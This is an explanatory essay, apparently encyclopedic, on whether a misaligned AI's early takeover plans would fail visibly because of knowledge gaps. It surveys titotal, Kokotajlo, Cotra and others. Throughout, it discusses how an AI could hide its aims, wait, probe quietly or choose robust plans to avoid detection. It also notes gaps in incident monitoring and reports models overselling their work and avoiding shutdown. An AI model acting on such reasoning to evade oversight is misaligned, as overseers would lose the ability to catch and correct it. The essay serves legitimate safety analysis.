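# Whether knowledge gaps would make a misaligned AI's early plans fail visibly

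## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains power that people can no longer take back. Alan Turing was writing about machines that might take control in 1951. Most of the argument since then has been about whether developers will build a system with any reason to try. A narrower dispute, which starts from the assumption that they have, is about what the system would know. It would have to deal with warehouses, banks, night watchmen and passwords, and many of the details are not in any textbook. Its first plans might fail because it didn't know some ordinary fact, and people might see the failure and recognize the danger while there was still time to deal with it. Alternatively, a system clever enough to be dangerous might also be able to avoid such failures.

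### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks right rather than by writing out its goals, and what earns the reward can differ from what they care about. In one simple experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

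Misalignment comes in degrees, most of which threaten nobody. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. The system is misaligned because its goal is undesirable, but nothing suggests that it would seek power. Much stronger misalignment is needed to conclude that some of the misaligned AI people deploy will try to disempower humanity. Whether training will produce such misalignment is a separate controversy, and the debate about knowledge gaps assumes that it does.

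*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several things that researchers mean by alignment and calls the relevant one "takeover avoidance". Here researchers fear that a system could optimise for undesirable effects in the real world and, expecting people to interfere, hide its objective until they no longer can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the usual scenario. AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they control. They could fake good behaviour during training and afterwards. By the time anyone finds out, they may have made many copies of themselves and compromised the systems designed to shut them down. In this scenario every early move works, which the optimists doubt.

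A takeover differs from a temporary crisis in that people cannot reverse it. Researchers disagree on how to draw this line. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions of a related term, "loss of control". Some, like that of the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, require that there be "no clear path to regaining control", while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply irreversibility. Their own scheme rates events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Deviations are the mildest category, and people can contain them fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, though this may take great resources. "Strict" loss of control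 is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

For the argument about ignorance, a takeover must be permanent but need not kill anyone. An AI that ran a country's institutions and could not be removed would qualify. A failed bid for power could be bounded in Stix and colleagues' sense, because it might do terrible harm and still leave people thoroughly alarmed and in charge.

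### Why reasoning might not be enough

*Contra EY* (2022), an essay written against Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an early statement of the idea that plans depend on details. Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger from AI since the early 2000s, had sketched a plan in which an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that send back proteins, persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, and grows microscopic machinery from the result. The essay objects that this sketch assumes everything works without much trial and error. It also gives the everyday example of a pencil. Making one from scratch takes saws, trucks and railways for the wood, a graphite mine in Sri Lanka, castor beans for the lacquer, another mine for the metal band, and rubber shipped from Indonesia. An AI that planned to do without people would have to replace all of that.

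The AI also could not simply take over a factory. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter who points out that even highly automated factories can make only a specific set of products, need physical adjustment to make anything else, and rely on people to load materials, move half-finished work between lines and test the output. The pencil example is more limited, because an AI willing to leave the human economy running could buy pencils. But the factory example also applies to more modest plans, since any of them will involve a machine, an office or a person that does not behave as the general description suggests.

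A knowledge gap is a fact that a plan depends on but the AI does not know. The fact may be about the physical world, an institution or people.

A physical gap is missing knowledge about how a particular object or material will behave. For example, a cook might follow a recipe exactly in a borrowed kitchen and still burn the cake because the oven runs twenty degrees hotter than its dial shows, a fact no cookbook contains.

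An institutional gap is a lack of knowledge about how an organisation works in practice. For example, a new employee might file an expense claim exactly as the handbook prescribes, then wait a month because they didn't know what all their colleagues know, that a copy has to go to the one person in accounts who approves claims.

A human gap concerns what somebody knows, wants or will do. For example, friends plan a surprise party without knowing that the guest of honour's brother can't keep a secret, and he tells the guest about it.

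These facts are all easy to learn by trying but hard to work out by thinking. The pseudonymous physicist titotal writes in *could a superintelligence deduce* that deductions need observations fit for the purpose. The cook can get those observations by risking a cake, but an AI plotting against its developers might be discovered while getting them.

Even a planner with excellent observations cannot predict some facts about the future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue this from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments help surprisingly little. For example, if the error in a forecast doubled every two days, each halving of the initial measurement error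 would add only two days of useful forecast. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the brain as a whole is chaotic.

Chaos rules out certainty about what particular people will do at particular moments, but the statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable. Many schemes need only the statistics. A fraudster who emails ten thousand people doesn't need to know which of them will pay. How much chaos hurts a plan depends on whether any step relies on what a particular person does at a particular moment.

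### The optimist argument

Put as a list of premises, the case for expecting early plans to fail in plain view goes like this:

1. A misaligned AI's early plans (the first plans for gaining power that it tries in the real world) depend on facts it does not know.
2. It cannot learn those facts beforehand without a serious risk of giving itself away.
3. It acts anyway.
4. The plan fails because of what the AI did not know.
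5. People notice the failure and understand what it was.
6. They do so in time to prevent a later, better attempt.

The conclusion is that people get a real chance to respond before any takeover.

The conclusion follows only if all six premises are true. Premise 1 is false if there are robust plans, meaning plans that work acceptably under many of the possibilities the planner can't rule out. Premise 2 is false if the AI can read the missing facts in documents its employer gives it, or can find them by probing, which means taking small, easy or deniable actions to see how the world responds. Premise 3 is false if the AI waits. Premise 4 is false if ignorance only delays the AI, and it fixes the plan as it goes. The last two are false if people mistake the failure for an ordinary software fault, or work out the truth a year late.

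Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all six together only about a 26% chance (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). Some of the premises are also in tension. An AI that knows how ignorant it is has a good reason to wait, so premises 1 and 3 fit together easily only if the AI is overconfident, in a hurry, or has little to lose. Premises 4 and 5 are in similar tension, because a plan that runs into an unknown fact at its first step will often fail while it is still small, and small failures are the easiest to overlook.

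Even if the argument fails, a takeover would not necessarily succeed. Developers might catch the system by inspecting it, without seeing a failed plan first. And if an AI never acts because it judges every plan hopeless, premise 3 is false, but the AI harms no one as long as its judgement stays the same.

### What makes a failure visible

A visible failure is one that people notice, trace to an AI and recognize as a misaligned AI's failed plan, while they can still act.

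A plan can fail without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that there is no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, and that providers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those whose effects are spread thin. It cites Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents they studied in generative AI cloud services. Those incidents were mostly product faults that users could see and had reason to complain about, whereas a failed plot would give no customer a reason to complain. Public databases offer limited help. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, relies on reputable news media, so it can only pick up events that someone has already noticed.

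Then someone has to connect the event with an AI. Security teams commonly classify intrusions with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI slipping out of control, the catalogue has no category for an insider threat from an authorised system that exceeds its intended limits. An investigator who finds an odd login and a missing file would most naturally look for a human thief. *Signals in the Noise* also reports that, as of June 2026, there was no confirmed, documented rogue AI incident against which to check a detection method.

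People who have all the facts about an event can still disagree in how they understand it. The usual term in this debate is "warning shot", meaning a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to act against a greater danger. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objects that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Gwern argues that by definition nothing bad happened that time, so some people will see only a minor, easily patched bug. That is slightly overstated, because an event can kill people and still be a warning of something worse. But the main objection holds, and people already have incidents to disagree about. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counted 698 publicly reported incidents of scheming or related behaviour in five months, none of them at the top of its severity scale.

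A takeover plan that failed visibly would be one kind of warning shot, and probably the most informative. Most events called warning shots are of other kinds, such as accidents, criminal misuse of a chatbot, or worrying laboratory results. These can alarm people without showing that an AI had a plan.

### Four ways a plan can end

For any given plan there are four outcomes:

- The AI never tries it.
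- It fails visibly.
- It fails unnoticed. Failures that people misread, or understand only when it is too late to act, belong here too.
- It succeeds.

The optimists' case depends on a visible failure, and the other three outcomes can look alike from outside for quite a while. One would expect a year without a visible failure if no misaligned AI existed, but also if such an AI were waiting, had failed quietly, or were partway to succeeding.

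If the AI makes more than one attempt, the question is whether a visible failure comes before the first success. Suppose each attempt has a fixed chance *v* of failing visibly and a fixed chance *s* of succeeding, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance that a visible failure comes first is then *v*/(*v* + *s*). If *v* is 20% and *s* is 5%, that chance is 80%, even though three in four attempts fail unnoticed. This is better for the optimists than the single chain of premises suggested, because a visible failure is still likely to come first when most failures go unnoticed, provided that successes are rarer than visible failures.

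The formula's main weakness is that it treats *s* as fixed. An AI could raise *s* by learning from each failure that goes unnoticed, or it could wait until *s* is high and so avoid the clumsy attempts. The formula also leaves out what people do once they understand what they have seen.

The three positions in the dispute amount to different estimates of these quantities. Optimists expect ignorance of the world to make a misaligned AI's early plans fail visibly, and expect people to respond in time. Their main opponents reply that an AI capable enough to be a threat would learn first, probe cautiously, pick plans that need little special knowledge, or wait. A third group expects failures that people miss, misread or fail to act on. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly describes the response to the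 warning signs so far as "a collective shrug".

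## The case that ignorance would give an early plan away

The physicist titotal, who wrote about what a superintelligence could deduce, makes the fullest version of the optimist case in a series of essays running up to 2023. Some AI systems may want power and plot to get it, titotal concedes, but attempting a takeover requires far less ability than completing one. So titotal expects the first attempts to fail and people to learn from watching them.

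### Why flaws would survive training

Because all complex programs have bugs and all people have mental flaws, titotal infers that a human-level AI will have flaws too, unless there is a very good reason to think otherwise. Developers will remove the flaws that hurt the system's performance at its job, but they have little reason to look for others. Bobby Fischer's belief in wild conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. An AI built to make paperclips could likewise hold absurd ideas about geopolitics, because it would make paperclips just as well and nobody would check.

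The AI might try to correct itself, but it would have to use the same flawed judgement to do so. One of titotal's examples is an AI that updates its beliefs on evidence in the proper way but starts out practically certain that the earth is flat. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief H on evidence E, is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If the AI gives a hypothesis H a probability of exactly 1, then P(E) equals P(E | H), and Bayes' rule makes P(H | E) equal to 1 whatever the evidence E. If it instead gives odds of a million to one in favor of a flat earth, it needs evidence a million times more likely if the earth is round than if it is flat to reach even odds. Until then, it will explain away photographs from orbit with increasingly elaborate conspiracy theories.

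Few mistakes are that hard to correct. A system that gives a false belief ordinary prior odds will drop it after seeing ordinary evidence against it, so the errors most likely to last are the ones it never tests in its work.

According to titotal, the threshold for succeeding at a takeover is much higher than the threshold for attempting one. An AI past the lower threshold is clever enough, and free enough of bugs, to escape and attack people. Titotal expects huge numbers of AI versions to land between the two. One reader gave a good reason for the gap. Developers train an AI to do things that resemble the opening moves of a takeover, such as talking an operator into something, but not the later stages, so an AI could keep improving at starting a takeover while hardly improving at finishing one.

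Other readers doubted that the later stages would stay so unfamiliar. Companies want AI systems that can plan strategy, find security holes, persuade people and run large organisations, and will train them to do these things. Running a multinational has much more in common with taking control of people than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories.

Another worry was that AI would cross the gap too quickly for anyone to learn much. Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best ones within months. But titotal points out that a Go program can play against itself at machine speed. He thinks most of the tasks in a takeover would be more like driving, where freak events matter and experience builds up only as fast as real traffic moves. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers after years of practice on real roads, which fits titotal's account but also shows that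 such learning can eventually succeed. The car companies had permission to practise in public, which an AI plotting against its developers would not have.

### The table with a "warning shot" in it

In 2023 titotal sorted AI systems by whether they want to take over and whether they could:

| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Could not succeed | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
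| Could succeed | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

The label "human extinction" also covers enslavement, so that cell represents takeover in general. The optimist case depends on the cell above it, where an AI is plotting to conquer the world but can't. If it attacks anyway, people defeat it. They then guard against whatever it tried, which makes it less likely that the next AI could succeed, and put more money and people into safety research, which makes it less likely that the next AI will want to take over.

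An early plan gives a warning only if an AI that can't win attacks anyway. One that holds back because it knows it can't win gives no warning. titotal accepts that weaker systems might not want to take over precisely because they see that they have no chance. The main reason given for expecting some of them to act regardless is that an AI that waits may be overtaken by a stronger one with different goals.

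A later essay by titotal gives a reason to think this difficulty is worse. It compares training to timing mice in a maze without watching them. A mouse that squeezes through a hole in the wall beats one that learns the maze, so the experimenter ends up breeding mice that cheat. AI systems selected this way would be good at looking competent, and their plots would presumably look better than they were. But titotal also expects such systems to be too lazy to try to conquer the world, which would be good news but would also mean few warning shots.

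To illustrate the table, titotal imagines that one AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion could take over. Nearly every AI then falls in the warning-shot cell. If only one in a thousand of those openly rebelled, there would be about a million failed rebellions for each AI able to succeed (10⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁶). In this scenario, the world reacts, and the friendly share rises in later rounds to one in a thousand and then to a half. The share able to take over stays at one in a billion because closer monitoring cancels out the extra computing power.

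titotal doesn't offer these numbers as a forecast, but the way they work is a problem too. They treat every AI as a separate draw, whereas a few companies train the leading models and run vast numbers of copies of each. A million copies of one model have much the same abilities and the same blind spots. If the model is capable of a takeover, a million capable AIs turn up on the same day. Copies do differ in their instructions and surroundings, so one might rebel while the rest wait, but the number of independent tries at building a capable AI is nowhere near a billion.

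A weaker version of the argument still holds. If ability rises gradually from one model to the next, some model should be capable enough to attempt a plan before any model is capable enough to succeed. There might then be only a few failures to learn from, so it would matter much more whether people understand each one.

One critic replied that stories like these stop too early, because if an AI doesn't destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal answered that each failure would make the next attempt harder. If a rogue AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, regulation, research and better security would follow, and the next rogue AI might have to fight a thousand equally powerful safe AIs. If the task gets harder faster than AI gets better, no AI will ever be capable enough to succeed.

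### Backflip steps

An AI could read every manual on backflips and still fall over the first time it tried one in a robot body. In discussion with readers, titotal used "backflip steps" to mean the parts of a plan that the AI doesn't have enough data to get right in advance, so it has to try them and hope. The main example is running a secret worldwide conspiracy, for which there is no training set. The best-kept conspiracies leave few records, and the AI can get caught running a practice conspiracy just as it can running a real one.

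In the takeover plan that titotal finds most plausible, the AI would build up money and influence through a company or small country that believed it was in charge, then use its laboratories to develop a weapon that nobody could resist. titotal thinks this is much more likely to work than growing tiny machines in a beaker, but still expects an early AI to fail at it, because the plan has many steps and involves many people, who are hard to predict.

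Part of titotal's reason for thinking that every plan would contain a backflip comes from computational physics, where knowing the relevant laws often isn't enough to predict what a material will do. The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. In principle, anyone can calculate it by solving the Schrödinger equation. But the electrons all affect one another, so an exact solution needs a value for every combination of their positions. With N electrons and K grid points along each of three dimensions, that takes about K³ᴺ numbers. For a salt crystal with 28 electrons and ten points per dimension, this comes to 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

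Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for GW, one of the most accurate, grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons. In titotal's example, a supercomputer that needs 100 minutes for 100 electrons would need about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. The answer may still be off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. To get a more accurate answer, somebody has to make the material and measure it.

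Missing information can be just as bad. Suppose an AI has chatted with an employee for a week and wants to guess the employee's password on the first try. It finds a note saying the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The cat was named by its previous owner, whom the employee's parents met only once, twenty years ago. The chat contains almost no evidence about the name, so more computing power won't help.

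A reader objected that a real AI would look for a security hole instead of guessing the password. titotal agreed that this was smarter and said the example was only meant to show a task that an AI might want to do but couldn't. The objection still points to a weakness in the general claim, because an impossible step blocks a plan only if there is no way around it.

titotal looked most closely at Yudkowsky's plan, the one with the proteins in the beaker, because Yudkowsky had presented it as a lower bound on what a powerful AI could do. For each stage, titotal asked whether an AI could get it right within the first few tries with almost no experiments. Fooling the laboratory seemed easy, but designing proteins that assemble into a working factory did not, because the AI would have to predict how they interact with one another and with everything around them. One such stage is enough to make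 the whole plan depend on experiments.

Critics objected that results about hard problems usually concern a whole class of problems, and that the particular case a planner cares about may be easy. They also pointed out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, did far better than earlier approximations by learning from data, although titotal notes that it is nearer 90% accurate than 99.9%. They added that Magnus Carlsen beats nearly everyone at chess without playing perfectly.

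The weakest part of the argument seems to be the move from one plan to all plans. titotal says the failure of Yudkowsky's plan raises the possibility that all such plans are infeasible, and asks anyone who disagrees to produce a feasible one. The request is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the general claim. Ignorance would protect people only if every plan the AI would seriously consider included a step it would fail for lack of knowledge, because a takeover needs only one plan without such a step.

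### Learning by failing

If the AI can't calculate a step, it has to experiment. titotal expects this to make the plan take much longer, allow mistakes through bad luck, and give people something to detect. Private calculation is risky too, because an AI that spent half its computing power secretly modelling proteins would be slower than a rival that didn't. Its developers might drop it, or look into why it was so slow and find the plot.

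Other sceptics stress how long it takes to make new things work, however clever the people involved. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, with a great deal of testing and know-how that its builders could only gain on the job. One reply is that someone who knows exactly what to do needs fewer tries, just as expert speedrunners finish video games much faster than merely good players, even without exploiting bugs. But speedrunners gain that skill by playing the same game repeatedly and failing constantly, so the comparison supports the sceptics at least as much.

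There is a more general reason to expect failures while an AI is learning. A learner finds out where its picture of the world is wrong when something doesn't go as predicted. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in learning whether it succeeded is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

Seeing whether an attempt succeeds gives an AI one bit of information if the odds were even, but only about 0.08 bits on average if success was 99% likely. An AI that only tried things it was nearly sure of would stay safe from detection but learn slowly from its own successes and failures. To learn quickly from them, it would have to fail often.

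The AI could make these mistakes in private, though, on its own copy of a computer system, or read about how other people failed. The argument that ignorance would expose a plan is strongest for skills that need other people's unwitting cooperation, such as recruiting conspirators, where one bad attempt may lead the recruit to call the police.

### Chaos, and planning around it

Better methods might some day make the band gap easy to calculate. Chaos is a firmer limit, and Heninger and Johnson argue that in some domains one can prove that it puts a ceiling on prediction, even for an arbitrarily intelligent system. They are answering Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined a mind that knew all the forces and positions in nature and so saw the future as clearly as the past. In a chaotic system a small initial error *e*₀ grows roughly as *e*₀ exp(λ*t*), where λ is the rate of growth. It reaches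 the largest tolerable error, Δ, at about

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/*e*₀)

How far ahead a weather forecast can reach depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so better instruments extend it only a little. Measurement also can't improve forever, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify that to everyday size surprisingly fast.

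A planner can often fall back on statistics, but not always. Heninger and Johnson describe some chaotic systems whose statistics also change unpredictably, and others that settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. It isn't clear whether the public's reaction to an AI's scheme would be like that, but if it were, the AI could misjudge even a large crowd's average response.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied to Heninger and Johnson that a good planner doesn't need to predict unpredictable things. People who can't forecast next month's weather still build houses that withstand most of it. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. Similarly, an AI could choose plans that don't depend on anything it can't foresee.

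That seems right, so chaos alone doesn't make a plan fail. But as another reader pointed out, steering a chaotic system takes continued intervention, and whoever loses contact with the system loses control of it. Other people may also be steering, and if they react faster than the AI, they can cancel out a small push. So an AI that copes with chaos by correcting its course has to keep watching and acting, which gives people more chances to notice it. A plan that needed only one push, and worked whatever happened afterwards, would avoid this problem.

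### What has aged

In 2023 titotal thought that human-level AI was at least decades away. Forecasters who follow the field closely now give much shorter timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system might still be poor at other tasks, so the two forecasts are for different events, but they are hard to reconcile.

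The assumption that AI would stay specialised has held up less well, and it matters more to the argument. titotal expected the best systems to be teams of narrow AIs under a manager that might not be very bright, much as a relay team of a swimmer, a cyclist and a runner beats the best triathlete. Each part would know almost nothing outside its own job. Developers have instead focused mostly on general models trained on a very wide range of work. titotal had conceded in discussion that an AI trained across many fields would be far more likely to succeed at a takeover than one trained to solve mathematics problems. Training across more fields leaves fewer places for a flaw to go unnoticed.

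Some more recent doubts are also out of date. In the 2025 essay *Slopworld 2035*, titotal cited language models' poor results on the USA mathematical olympiad and rejected as unreasonable a set of projections that included AI proving unsolved theorems within one to three years. AI systems have since proved theorems that were unsolved at the time. Still, titotal thought the usual takeover scenarios were less likely than the one the essay describes, in which people ruin society by putting mediocre AI in charge of it.

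But a computer can check a mathematical answer at once, and titotal had said AI might disappoint in fields without such quick checks. That part of the case is still open. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode recorded in July, treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. Attempts to measure this gap include a real café and a real shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own.

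## The case that a capable AI would avoid visible mistakes

An AI plotting against its developers can delay its plan until it knows more, unlike an AI managing a café, which has to open the café in the morning whether or not it understands the suppliers. Most people who reply to titotal start from this difference. They argue that a system clever enough to be a threat is probably clever enough to notice that a plan is about to go wrong.

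Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) compares a misaligned AI to an American who secretly supports the Soviet Union. A foolish supporter makes speeches in the town square or sets off a homemade bomb at the nearest military base and achieves nothing, while a smart one acts like a patriot, spends years getting into the CIA and waits for a chance to pass on information. Most people couldn't manage this because they are bad liars and mostly want ordinary things like food and families, but an AI with one overriding goal might do better.

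The same essay argues that fixing bugs might not help, because developers will catch the AIs that are too stupid to hide their failures and miss the ones that hide them well. An AI with faulty reasoning might still do something stupid that kills a lot of people. But if its reasoning is sound and only its goals are wrong, it will behave well until it no longer needs to.

### The narrow range

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that a frightening but unsuccessful takeover attempt was unlikely. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician, which escapes and takes over North Korea before anyone stops it. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between "too stupid" to do any damage that would scare people and "too smart to fail" at a takeover. A system within that range would probably realise that it could still fail, and wait.

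This argument depends mostly on AIs being patient. If AIs in the range wait, there could be no failed attempts even if the range is as wide as titotal thinks. If they don't wait, a narrow range only limits how long people have to see a failed attempt. For example, if AI progress crosses the range in six months, an impatient system could still try and fail during that time.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect little warning from AIs far below superintelligence. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they point out that primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. Similarly, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. This explains why dangerous ability might build up for a long time with few visible effects. But many rockets exploded before people reached the moon, so the analogy doesn't show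 that the last stretch to superintelligence will be free of accidents.

The width of the range also depends on what counts as scaring people. Kokotajlo counted only an event that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed the danger. One critic replied that COVID-19 probably wouldn't meet that standard as a warning about worse pandemics. The critic also questioned whether the range was narrow for humans, since nobody can take over the world alone but plenty of people can kill others or frighten everyone who hears about them. The critic expected AI employees to embezzle money and AI soldiers to desert long before any AI could win a war.

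Kokotajlo allowed for one exception. An AI in the range might have so little to gain from waiting that it would gamble on a 1% chance, get part of the way and fail. He put the probability of something like this at about 5%.

### Which abilities come first

Another version of the argument arose in a discussion of a post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who expected the first advanced AI systems to be very similar to one another. Training a model costs far more than running it, so organisations would run many copies of the same one, and competitors would imitate whatever had worked. If that model was deceptive, its copies could all act against people at once, when nobody could undo the damage.

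Similarity would also weaken titotal's argument that weak AIs would attack early because they risk being overtaken. If the next model will probably have much the same goals, the current one loses less by waiting. Critics doubted this because it isn't clear why two separately trained models would go wrong in the same way, and because humans still fail to coordinate despite being built very much alike.

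One critic thought Hubinger was assuming a sudden jump from AIs that could hardly deceive anyone to AIs that could coordinate a flawless revolt. Kokotajlo replied that the argument didn't need a jump. He distinguished the ability to take over the world, the ability to deceive people, and the ability to know whether a takeover would work, and said all three could improve gradually. But if an AI gets good at deceiving people and judging its chances before it gets good at taking over, it won't try until it is likely to succeed. He compared this to a mutiny, in which the sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may get no warning even though their strength grew slowly.

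The argument is easier to compare with the narrow-range one if all these abilities lie on a single scale. Let *A* be the level at which an AI could do something alarming, *H* the level at which it can hide its aims and judge its chances, and *W* the level at which it could win. Failed attempts that alarm people then come from AIs that are above *A* but below both *H* and *W*, a range of width

min(*H*, *W*) − *A*

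If this is negative, there is no such range. The narrow-range argument puts *W* close to *A*, while the order-of-abilities argument puts *H* low. With *A* at 50 and *W* at 100, an *H* of 60 leaves only a fifth of the original range, and an *H* below 50 leaves none of it. Real abilities don't fit this neatly on a single scale. For example, an AI might be able to fool a customer long before it could fool a security team.

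A delay in one ability might not help much either. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* points out that if one crucial ability lags behind, people get time to study the others separately, but the others will be highly developed by the time the lagging one arrives. The longer AIs take to become capable of a takeover, the better they may be at deception by then.

*Treacherous Turn*, a short account of the idea that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop, quotes a 2016 objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He thinks a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. Others have called the result he predicts a "sordid stumble", in which the AI's first lies are so clumsy that people catch it.

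One reply is that there may be no clumsy first lie. Suppose a company trains a news feed to show stories that readers will rate as unbiased. The feed might learn that a blatantly slanted story makes the twenty around it look fair. It could get steadily better at manipulating readers just by continuing to pursue those ratings, without ever deciding to start lying.

However, by 2025 researchers had found large models deceiving people, scheming and avoiding shutdown, according to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. So AIs started deceiving people before they were good at it, which counts against the strictest version of the order-of-abilities argument. But a system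 that exaggerates its work may get credit for it straight away, whereas one that attempts a hopeless takeover gets nothing. The examples are also a biased sample, because they include only the deception that people detected.

The critic who had objected to the sudden jump saw lesser misdeeds as the more important warnings. He assumed that progress would be gradual and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AIs were capable of each kind of deliberate harm. On those assumptions, he gave a probability of roughly 90% to crimes on the scale of embezzlement, 60% to something with major damage, such as secretly blowing up a building, and only 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world. He and Kokotajlo were therefore closer on failed takeovers than they first appeared. They disagreed more about how much caution an embezzling AI would inspire.

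### Three ways round ignorance

Waiting helps only if the AI can eventually deal with its knowledge gaps. It can avoid steps that depend on what it doesn't know, learn the missing facts, or choose a plan that can work without them.

For example, suppose a thief wants to steal some papers from an office but doesn't know when the night guard makes his rounds. She could come in the daytime, when the rounds don't matter. She could learn his timetable by watching the building for a week, or by getting a job there as a cleaner. Or she could bring a mop and a convincing badge, so that it wouldn't matter much when he turned up.

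A reader made a similar reply to titotal's backflip example. The reader argued that an AI that can't do a backflip will know it can't, so it won't rely on a plan that needs one. If it has to do a backflip, it can find an innocent-looking way to learn, such as persuading someone to train it. The reader imagined a patient AI that used an ordinary computer to slowly build up wealth and power by exploiting conflicts between people and getting involved in important economic processes.

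titotal still expected some backflip steps in any such plan, but another reader replied that the AI could leave them until it had improved itself enough to manage them. That would make the main question how long the AI thought it had before a rival appeared.

Each way of dealing with knowledge gaps has a drawback. If the AI avoids plans that depend on facts it lacks, it has fewer to choose from, and perhaps none that would work. Probing for the missing facts takes time and may attract attention. The AI could learn more safely from the work people give it, as the cleaner does, but only about things the work involves. A robust plan usually needs something in reserve, such as spare money or a second route, which the AI has to get first.

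Recruiting conspirators would still be hard for the AI, since it can't safely learn by trial and error and would struggle to design a plan that survives a betrayal. But it might avoid the problem by hiring people for jobs that look ordinary and never telling them what the jobs are for. Optimists would have to show that an AI couldn't get what it needed that way.

### What training would teach an AI about itself

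A system could also fail because it didn't understand its own situation. One commenter on Kokotajlo's argument imagined an AI that destroys a data centre without realising that it is running there. Such an AI could do a lot of damage and then accidentally shut itself down.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) gives the most detailed argument that a misaligned AI's early plans are unlikely to fail visibly. Cotra follows an imaginary model called Alex, which a company trains on a wide range of tasks and rewards largely according to human judgement. She assumes that this method scales up to a system able to do scientific research by itself, that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, and that it takes only basic precautions against an AI takeover. She adopts the last two assumptions to see what would follow, without claiming that they are true.

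Cotra uses "situational awareness" for a set of skills that includes an agent's ability to tell itself apart from the rest of the world, understand what shaped it, and know who has power over it. Situational awareness comes in degrees. A character in a video game shows no sign of knowing about anything outside the game. A dog may know that it is less likely to get yelled at if it steals food while nobody is looking. Cotra expects Alex to be more like a literature student who knows how the professor's politics affect grades, or a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work will affect who makes partner.

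Cotra expects Alex, her hypothetical AI, to understand its situation because evidence about it would appear throughout its training. People would rate Alex's answers, and the ratings would show what they notice and miss. They would probably tell Alex that it was a machine learning model, since knowing this would make it a better assistant. If the company wanted Alex to do AI research, Alex would have to understand how people train systems like itself. Cotra thinks such facts would be as obvious to Alex as that objects fall when dropped. Hiding all of them from Alex would make it much less useful.

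This part of the argument is convincing, but it covers only some of the knowledge a plot needs. Training would give Alex what the report calls situational knowledge, mostly about the people who trained it and the tasks they set, with less about the world outside the laboratory. Alex could understand the company's reward system perfectly and still not know which bank clerk checks large transfers by telephone. In Cotra's scenario, it reaches the outside world only when the company connects huge numbers of copies to the internet and puts them to work.

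Cotra also considers what would happen if Alex misjudged its chances and people caught it. The easiest response would be to give it a large negative reward and train it on similar situations until the behaviour stopped. But this would penalise only attempts that people can detect and punish, not a quick, successful coup. She therefore expects the training to make Alex more patient. In that case the first attempt would fail visibly, as titotal predicts, but people's response might make the next attempt harder to see. This argument depends on her assumption that the company takes only the obvious precautions. A company that stopped using the model and tried to find out why it had attacked would be in a better position.

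### Far superior systems and the first ones able to try

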